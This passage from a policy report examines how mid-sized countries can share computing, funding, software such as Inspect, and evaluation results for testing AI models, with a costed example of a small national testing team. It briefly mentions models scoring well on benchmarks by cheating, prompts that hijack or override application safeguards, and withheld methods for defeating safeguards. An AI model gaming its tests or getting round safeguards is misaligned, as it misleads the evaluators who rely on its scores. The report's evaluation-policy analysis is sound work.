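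Academics and public bodies apply through other programmes. *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, a guide from the Czech supercomputing centre IT4Innovations, lists awards ranging from small amounts for debugging code to "extreme scale" projects. Nagar and Eaves note that companies can join EuroHPC's research programme if they promise to publish their results, a condition that would suit most independent evaluators.

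Britain has committed £2 billion by 2030 to public computing, mostly for AI, and wants to increase its capacity twentyfold. RAND's *AI ecosystems in the Netherlands and the UK* (2026), a summary of research commissioned by the British foreign ministry, warns that applicants already want more time on the national machines than is available. The AI Security Institute has priority access to public computing, which leaves it better off than most applicants. Other governments could copy that rule at little cost, since it only changes who gets computing time first.

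India is building a cloud marketplace for researchers, students and entrepreneurs, which Nagar and Eaves described in 2025 as still at an early stage.

These programmes mainly narrow the gap between universities and companies in the same place. They do little about the gap between countries and may widen it. A researcher in Port of Spain can't apply to NAIRR, and EuroHPC exists to serve users in Europe.

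### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the clearest example of governments, companies and philanthropies pooling money for AI safety. Britain's AI Security Institute, which leads the project, launched it in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The contributors include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

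More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those teams improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding. At most 7.5% of applications succeeded, compared with 19% of NSF proposals in fiscal 2025. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. The project can also offer computing and advice from the institute's researchers.

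The winners work in only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Without the number of applications from each country, it's hard to tell whether the selection favoured established institutions or reflected who applied. Either way, an open competition is unlikely to do much for countries with few specialists.

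The project also funds research on making AI safe rather than a permanent testing team. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which is designing an AI system whose reasoning people can inspect. Another went to economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. OpenAI can help pay for this research without much awkwardness, especially since outside experts assess the proposals. If the project tested OpenAI's models, it would be much harder to justify taking a fifth of its money from the company.

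Pooling did not guarantee continuity either. In February the UK AI Security Institute said that applications for a second round would open in the summer. It now says in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

The institute has smaller funds of its own, such as the Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project to universities and non-profits in Britain and abroad. But according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*, it normally pays monthly in arrears, once recipients have reported on their milestones. A team spending £200,000 over a year would have to cover about £17,000 each month before being reimbursed. A large university could do this easily, but a new non-profit in Nairobi might be unable to accept the grant.

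### Pooling money to build a model

Some proposals would have countries share the cost of building AI as well as studying it. *Capability club*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations shortly before India's AI summit in February 2026, proposes a club of middle powers such as the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would fund joint research, partly on alternatives to today's methods, and share computing power. The EU plans to spend €20 billion on AI "gigafactories" with up to 100,000 advanced chips each. Other members could pay to use them and give Europeans access to their own computing power in return.

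The club might work on governance later. ECFR thinks most middle powers currently care more about innovation, and points to the light rules in Japan and India. ECFR is probably right about what those governments would sign, but delaying governance would leave independent evaluators waiting. If the EU builds five gigafactories of 100,000 chips each, it could help evaluators by reserving 1% of the chips for independent evaluation. That would provide 5,000 chips, about as many as Nagar and Eaves estimate the whole NAIRR pilot had.

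*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, argues for a joint frontier model. It compares training a model to writing a book, and running it to printing copies. Training costs the same however many countries use the model, so countries save a great deal by sharing that cost. Each can then pay to run as many copies as it needs. The essay cites Airbus and the European physics laboratory CERN as evidence that countries can manage such projects together.

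Its evidence on talent is weaker. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who moved to American companies years ago, and many of them may not want to go back.

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) is more sceptical but takes the idea seriously. It appeared in June, just after the US order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5. It argues that a country needs its own frontier model, at almost any price, if the best AI gives its owners a decisive economic and military advantage and the United States is too unpredictable to supply it. Leicht has doubts about both conditions but thinks the evidence for them is growing, and for now still prefers that allies negotiate secure access to American models.

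A serious attempt would need money from several governments, because middle powers' capital markets are too shallow and none of their governments could afford it alone. Leicht expects that the EU, Canada and Australia could form a coalition at short notice, while Britain, Japan and South Korea would probably hesitate to upset the United States. Washington could also break up the group by offering one member new data centres and an exemption from export controls, which would add an outside reward for leaving to the free-riding problem in the ten-country example. To prevent this, members would have to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance.

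### Testing costs far less than building

| What countries could pay for together | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| A five-person testing team | $2.2 million a year |
| A body the size of Britain's AI Security Institute | $88 million a year |
| Training one leading model | Hundreds of millions of dollars now, and perhaps several billion within a few years |
| The EU's planned gigafactories | €20 billion |

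The estimates for training come from the essay on the OECD's website. The cost of one $500 million training run would pay for the testing team for more than 200 years. One per cent of the gigafactory money would fund the British institute for more than two years.

Building a model together does give countries more reason to keep paying than testing together, because they can refuse the model to countries that don't contribute, or charge them for it. They can't do that with test results once they have published them. A testing team also won't help a government whose main fear is that the United States will cut off its access to AI.

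But a joint model would be an expensive and indirect way for a government to find out whether the models its banks already use are safe, because studying it would reveal little about what OpenAI's or Anthropic's models can do. The club's governments would also become developers with a stake in good results for their own model, so any evaluators they paid would need protection from their influence.

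A testing pool should also be easier to hold together. The United States has less reason to break up a group that tests American models than one that competes with them. It might still do so unintentionally, because Britain gets unreleased models through its own agreements with developers and may not want to risk those for the sake of nine partners.

### Slow decisions and quarrels over location

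Public money often arrives too late for testing. The Challenge Fund's timetable implies eight to ten weeks from application to decision, while some evaluators get only a few days with a model before its release.

Approval can be faster. NAIRR decides at the end of each month on requests that arrive by the 15th, so applicants wait two to six weeks. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* promises approval within four working days. For Playground access, EuroHPC JU takes at most two working days, because reviewers check only whether the applicant is eligible and the project is technically sound. A testing fund could avoid the wait by giving approved evaluators a yearly allowance to use when a developer offers them a model.

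Members may also argue over who hosts the facilities. EuroHPC deals with this partly by spreading its AI Factories across Europe. The essay on the OECD's website instead recommends a few core sites, so that each attracts enough talented people. Spreading facilities out has a serious drawback for training a frontier model, because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly and long distances slow that exchange. Researchers in France and at the University of Bristol are working on ways to train models across several sites.

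A testing team can rent the few chips it needs anywhere, so their location hardly matters, but members would still have to agree on where the staff work. For a Network secretariat, Adan, Guest and Araujo list several options, including the British or American institute, the OECD, the UN, or a rotation like the G7 presidency. A small technical team would probably lose people with every move, even though rotation sounds fair.

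### Who would control the fund?

A country that pays half the budget will expect a say in how the fund spends it. Adan, Guest and Araujo propose formalising some of this inequality in the Network by giving full voting rights to countries with established AI safety institutes. Countries with newer programmes could join working groups but not vote. Britain and the United States would probably hold the permanent posts in the secretariat.

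The case for limiting which countries can vote is that a large group of equals may struggle to agree on anything, and some members may not be able to keep sensitive information secure. But the countries with the most to gain from a shared team would then have no vote on what it tested.

A fund could instead weaken the link between payment and control by giving every member one vote and setting aside a fifth of its budget for tests that members choose individually. If the fund had ten members and an annual budget of $2.2 million, each member would have $44,000 a year for its own tests. Running the 156 Kiswahili tasks from the Network's agent exercise eight times would cost about $2,500 per model, at a little under $2 per attempt. Kenya could test several models and still have most of its money left to pay Kiswahili speakers to check the results.

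Equal votes wouldn't stop the largest payer from threatening to leave, but a limit on contributions would weaken that threat because the fund could survive the loss of any one member. If no member could pay more than a quarter of the budget, the United States and the EU would each pay $550,000, and the others could divide the rest in proportion to economic output. Kenya's bill would rise to only about $10,000.

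Large countries might contribute less if they had less control, but with a budget this small, even the largest contributor would spend a tiny fraction of what Britain spends on its institute. The problem would be much worse for a joint frontier model, where a quarter of the cost could be a billion dollars.

### The same suppliers, and still no closed models

Users of a public supercomputer still depend on the companies that dominate AI hardware. Nagar and Eaves note that firms such as Nvidia design most leading AI chips and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them. RAND finds that Britain and the Netherlands remain heavily dependent on American cloud companies. Even China, which has a national computing network and more than 30 city computing centres, seems to have run short of advanced chips because of US export controls.

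Owning a machine is still much safer than relying on provider credits, because a company can't easily take back a supercomputer it has delivered. Members will depend on suppliers again when the machine needs replacing, but buying together may then get them better terms, as RAND suggests for Britain and the Netherlands. A testing pool also needs few chips and can often use older ones, so a chip shortage would affect it much less than it would affect a joint frontier model.

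Pooling helps least with closed models. Adan, Guest and Araujo advised in 2024 against seeking pre-release access for the whole Network because sensitive information could leak to rivals, developers would want to decide whom to trust, and the Network had no way to pressure them. The disputes over Mythos in 2026 mostly support their reasoning, since even Britain temporarily lost access.

Still, one shared team might get further than ten separate institutes, because a developer would have to vet five people instead of fifty and answer one request instead of ten. Kenya and Australia could query a model through the team without holding a copy. But either the developer or the US government could refuse the request.

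The pool would be more likely to succeed if the EU joined, because the European Commission could appoint the shared team as its independent experts under the AI Act. The team would then have a legal way to access closed models on the European market, though the Commission might not let it share all its findings with members outside the EU.

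## How far can smaller actors rely on shared tests, tools and results?

A small institute can get good testing software for free and look up many results that somebody else has paid for. This saves a lot of work, especially on risks that are much the same everywhere. Accepting another institute's verdict on a model is harder. Small medicines regulators routinely rely on other regulators' assessments, but they have legal powers, detailed files and fairly stable products, which AI evaluators mostly lack.

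### Britain's Inspect framework

An evaluator that starts from nothing has to write code to send tasks to a model, give it tools, recover from dropped connections, score the answers and record what happened. The UK's AI Security Institute has written this code already and released it in May 2024 as Inspect, which anyone can use and modify. UK AISI's *Inspect* describes three main parts of an evaluation:

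- The dataset is usually a table of tasks, each with a correct answer or some guidance for grading.
- The solver gets the model to attempt the task. The simplest solver sends a prompt and collects the answer, while others let the model use tools over many steps or criticise its own work.
- The scorer marks the result, either with a fixed rule or by asking a second model.

For the Kenyan phishing test described at the start, the dataset would hold the scam scenarios, the solver would give the model its mock email account, and the scorer would check whether the email went out. To test another company's model, the team would change the model's name in the command and supply the right access key. Inspect also logs each attempt, so the team can see why one failed.

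Inspect Evals, a companion collection, has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, METR built its own testing platform on top of Inspect, and other governments also use Inspect. Apollo Research abandoned its own framework after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build.

The software is free, but the evaluator still has to pay for the model. Large agent tests also require a secure place to run code that the model writes, a way to control spending, and hardware for any open-weight models. The British institute's Playbook explains how it built these systems and links to the code where it can. That should help a new team avoid many mistakes, although a team of three would struggle to run all of these systems.

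### Who keeps the tests working?

Free tests need maintenance, and in September 2025 Inspect Evals, a collection of them, nearly ran short of it. In an appeal titled *Inspect Evals*, Arcadia Impact, the non-profit that then managed the collection, asked for $50,000 to cover three months. Arcadia had requested enough money from the British institute for three full-time staff but got enough for 1.2. That funding would have paid for about two-thirds of the engineering time needed just to answer most bug reports and contributions on schedule.

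The British and American institutes both used the collection, so a fairly small gap in one contract could have slowed testing in two countries. Individual grant-makers, including Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo, filled the gap. Hobbhahn argued that a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* shows that another London non-profit has since taken over the repository. It accepts code only from people it has approved, but anyone can report a fault or list their own evaluation in a public register. A small institute could therefore make its tests easy to find without persuading the maintainers to adopt them, which might be difficult. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) reports that the maintainers favoured tests with research citations and a major lab or academic group behind them,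 though they also tried to fill gaps. A new fraud test in Kiswahili, for example, would fill a gap but might have no citations.

### What Singapore borrows and what it builds

Singapore's open-source toolkit, Moonshot, is designed more for testing applications, such as a bank's chatbot, than the models underneath. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) explains how to test such applications for five risks: false information, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks, and prompts that override an application's safeguards.

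Singapore borrows some tests and writes others itself. IMDA recommends a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, for content that is harmful or illegal in a Western context. It also points to tests from Meta and Microsoft that check for prompts that hijack an application. It focuses its own work on tests covering Singapore's facts, its law and content that is harmful there, along with versions for South-East Asia that neighbouring countries could use.

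In January 2026, all of Singapore's own core benchmarks were still in development, while several of the borrowed ones were ready to use. Local tests are slow to build even for a rich state that started early. IMDA recommends no ready-made benchmark for bias or data leaks, because these risks depend too much on what each application does and which records it can access.

Singapore also plans to help customers find competent testers. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reports that the foundation behind Moonshot would begin accrediting testing companies in the third quarter of 2026. Other governments could consult the list of accredited companies before hiring one.

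### Reusing other people's results

Hugging Face says that a developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same benchmark on the same model, because none of them publishes results in a form the others can use. In February 2026 the EvalEval Coalition launched Every Eval Ever, a public archive of results in a common format, to end this duplication.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which each record covers one test run. The record lists who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and the scores, including whether a high score is good or bad. Evaluators can also attach a file with every question and answer. Free software converts logs from Inspect and two other popular frameworks into this format.

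By May 2026 the archive held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues estimate conservatively that repeating those runs would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Test settings affect scores more than one might expect. LLaMA 65B received scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the MMLU exam from different evaluators, only because they used different testing software. The archive includes both scores and an explanation of how each was produced.

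A later team can look up a baseline in the archive instead of paying for one. It can also rerun a few questions to check that its own set-up gives similar answers. If the archived results include individual answers, the team can use them to shorten its own tests with the methods described earlier. OpenEval, a similar archive, has more than eight million individual responses from 64 benchmarks.

Detailed records also expose mistakes that a headline score would hide. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 older benchmarks on three models and compared the models' answers with those from the official runs. On one benchmark, the two runs had selected different questions despite following the same procedure. On another, a model had officially scored zero because its recorded answers were blank.

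But most public results are much less complete than this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 100,000 results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. In the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time.

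The results also lean towards English-language benchmarks. A ministry in Nairobi may therefore find little about how models perform in Kiswahili, even though one in London can learn a great deal from the free archive when comparing leading models.

### What the Network recommends

In July 2026 the Network published its first guidance for outside evaluators, International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It covers tests that already exist and that software can score. The main advice is roughly this:

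- Decide what the test should measure, and check that the benchmark really measures it.
- Use a framework such as Inspect or Moonshot instead of writing new code.
- Try a few tasks before paying for the full run.
- Adjust prompts and settings on one set of tasks, and report the score on another.
- Compare a sample of an AI judge's marks with human ones.
- Keep full logs, including the model's version and the company that hosted it.

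The Network's advice is sensible, but some of it is hard to follow with a small test. It suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for adjustments and the rest for the final score. An institute with 100 tasks would have about 25 left for the final score, and a score of 50% on 25 tasks has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The Network calls these shares a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks matters more. An institute with few tasks should probably make fewer adjustments and save more of its tasks for the final score.

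The guidance leaves out much of what a safety institute does. It doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. It also excludes attacks on safeguards, human uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave. It doesn't cover agents either, although the Network says many of the same practices apply to them. AISI says the Network will give agents particular attention next.

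The Network hasn't settled the two open questions that matter most to evaluators with small budgets: whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice, and which steps to drop when they can't afford them all. Until it does, a small institute that makes sensible cuts to its testing can't point to an international standard to defend its results.

### How medicines regulators rely on each other

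Few countries have the resources to examine every new medicine from scratch. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) therefore advises regulators to use each other's work where possible and concentrate on work that only they can do. That includes watching for side effects, checking products on the local market and overseeing local manufacturers and distributors.

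WHO also runs a registration procedure for diagnostic tests it has assessed. With the manufacturer's agreement, a national regulator can see WHO's confidential reports and use them to reach its own decision. WHO counts 41 national regulators in this scheme and 38 registrations, which took 71 days on average.

The Access Consortium goes further by dividing up new work. The medicines regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland formed it in 2007, and Britain's joined in 2020, according to the TGA, the Australian regulator. A company can apply to several members together. The agencies review different parts of the application and check each other's work, but each still decides for itself whether to approve the medicine. The TGA says a new online workspace will make joint reviews easier.

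APACMed (2026), an association of medical device companies, reports that some governments fear reliance means losing control over their own decisions, even though the national regulator keeps the final say. APACMed also complains that some programmes count agreements signed instead of time saved. AI safety institutes could easily make the same mistake, since signing a memorandum is much easier than using somebody else's test report.

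### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

A company can't sell a medicine without a regulator's approval, so it has a strong reason to hand over its data and let regulators share it. Outside the EU, AI developers mostly face no such requirement. Anthropic signed a memorandum promising to share findings about its models' abilities and risks with Australia's AI safety institute and to take part in joint tests. This is useful, but Australia has no licence that it could withhold if Anthropic stopped cooperating.

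Medicines regulators also work from long, detailed files in a familiar format. An AI institute's published report may be a few pages long, and the Network didn't name the models in its joint exercise. Every Eval Ever could supply part of a standard file, but developers would have to fill it in. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider had reported results, Reuel and colleagues found that the developers' reports contained none of the basic settings and the outsiders' reports contained only 17% of them on average.

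The third difference is that AI models change often, whereas a tablet has the same ingredients in Bern and Singapore and its maker needs permission for important changes. The Network also warns that two hosting companies may offer the same model with materially different capabilities. This makes reliance harder, but it is still possible if the relying authority knows exactly which version its partner examined. Medical devices, many of which contain software, also change quickly, and IMDRF (2026), an international group of device regulators, still recommends reliance as a way to cope with limited resources.

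Open-weight models come closest to meeting the conditions for relying on shared results, because every institute can repeat a partner's test on an identical copy. With closed models, a small state has to accept much more without checking it.

### A country of five million

Suppose a country of five million people with its own language wants to put a chatbot on its tax and benefits website. The government accepts the British institute's findings on whether the underlying model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its own three-person team tests only how the chatbot handles the national language and public services.

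The team writes 300 questions about tax, benefits and health care, and 50 longer tasks such as filling in a benefit claim. It runs each one eight times per round. At five cents per answer and $2 per longer task, one round costs about $900, so six rounds a year cost about $5,500. In each round, native speakers also check one answer to every question and task. At five minutes each and $30 an hour, that adds about $5,000 a year.

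With three salaries at the $150,000 assumed earlier, the total is about $460,000, or nine cents per resident. This is about a fifth of the cost of the five-person evaluator. Nearly all of it pays for staff, who still have plenty to do:

- They have to find out which version of the model the British tested, with which settings, and whether the chatbot uses the same one.
- They should repeat a small part of the British work in their own language. If the model refused 95% of dangerous requests in English, the team could translate 60 of them. It would expect about three harmful answers if language made no difference, and twelve if the refusal rate had dropped to 80%, so even this small sample would usually reveal the problem.
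- They have to test the whole application, because its filters, instructions and access to tax records aren't part of the model that the British tested.
- They must decide which score is good enough. IMDA says no single threshold suits every application, and a wrong answer about a benefit deadline could cost somebody a month's income.
- After the launch, they need to collect complaints and test again when the supplier changes something.

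The government also remains responsible for the decision to launch. If the chatbot tells pensioners to file the wrong form, the government must answer for the mistake, even if it relied on a report from London.

### Leaked questions and secret findings

The team's 300 questions, like the Kenyan phishing tasks, should stay private, as the Network suggests. Otherwise they may leak into training data, and a model with internet access might find the answers during the test.

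That conflicts with the case for sharing detailed records, since the files in Every Eval Ever can include the questions and the correct answers. The team could publish its scores, settings and a few examples straight away, and release the rest once it has written replacements. If a neighbouring country uses the same language, the team could run the secret test on the neighbour's chatbot and share only the results. The neighbour would have to trust the team, but would save months of work.

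The larger partner will also keep some findings secret, such as working methods for defeating a safeguard. This usually shouldn't matter much. A country deciding whether to launch a tax chatbot needs to know which version failed, how often, and whether the developer has fixed the problem, but it doesn't need the prompt that produced instructions for making anthrax.

Trade secrets are harder to share, because the British institute may have promised the developer not to pass them on. Medicines regulators share them with the company's consent. A government buying the chatbot could similarly require the supplier to obtain permission for the government's evaluators to read the relevant reports in confidence. One small buyer might be refused, but several countries using the same clause would have a better chance.

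### Shared mistakes

When many institutes use the same test, they also share its faults. Arcadia's users reported some that were easy to miss, such as badly configured tools and models that scored well by cheating. An update to software the tests relied on could break an evaluation or change how it worked without anyone noticing. The American institute based its version of Cybench, a hacking benchmark, on the copy in Inspect Evals. If five institutes ran the same faulty copy, their matching results would look like strong confirmation even though they all came from the same mistake.

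It still makes more sense for institutes to use common tools than for each to write its own software. Five separate programs would probably contain more mistakes in total, with fewer people looking for them, and a correction to shared code helps everyone who installs it. Each institute should then run perhaps 20 tasks through a different program and read some of the model's answers in full. Comparing scores with published ones, as the Network suggests, is a weaker check if the published scores came from the same code.

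### When a partner stops testing

Even a well-run partner can stop publishing. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard had paused tests of new models by April 2026 to work on making its results more reliable. A partner can also lose access to a model, as the dispute over Mythos 5.1 showed. In The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex says an institute that depends on developers to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and calls for mandatory testing.

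Losing a supplier of software is less serious, because users can keep their copies and someone else can take over maintenance. Anthropic has handed Petri, its tool for testing models for deception and similar behaviour, to the non-profit Meridian Labs to keep the tool independent of any developer. Old test results also remain useful for as long as people use the model that was tested, but they can't show whether its replacement is safe.

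A second partner would help if its access to models doesn't depend on the same developer's permission. Britain and Japan both rely on voluntary arrangements with Anthropic, so a change in the company's policy could cut off both at once. The EU's AI Office would complement Britain better than Japan does because it can demand access to models on the European market, although it may not be free to share what it finds.

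If neither partner has tested a new model, the country of five million can keep its chatbot on the old one until somebody tests the new one, as long as the contract lets it refuse the upgrade and the supplier keeps the old model running. But it can do little to stop citizens from using the new model on their phones.
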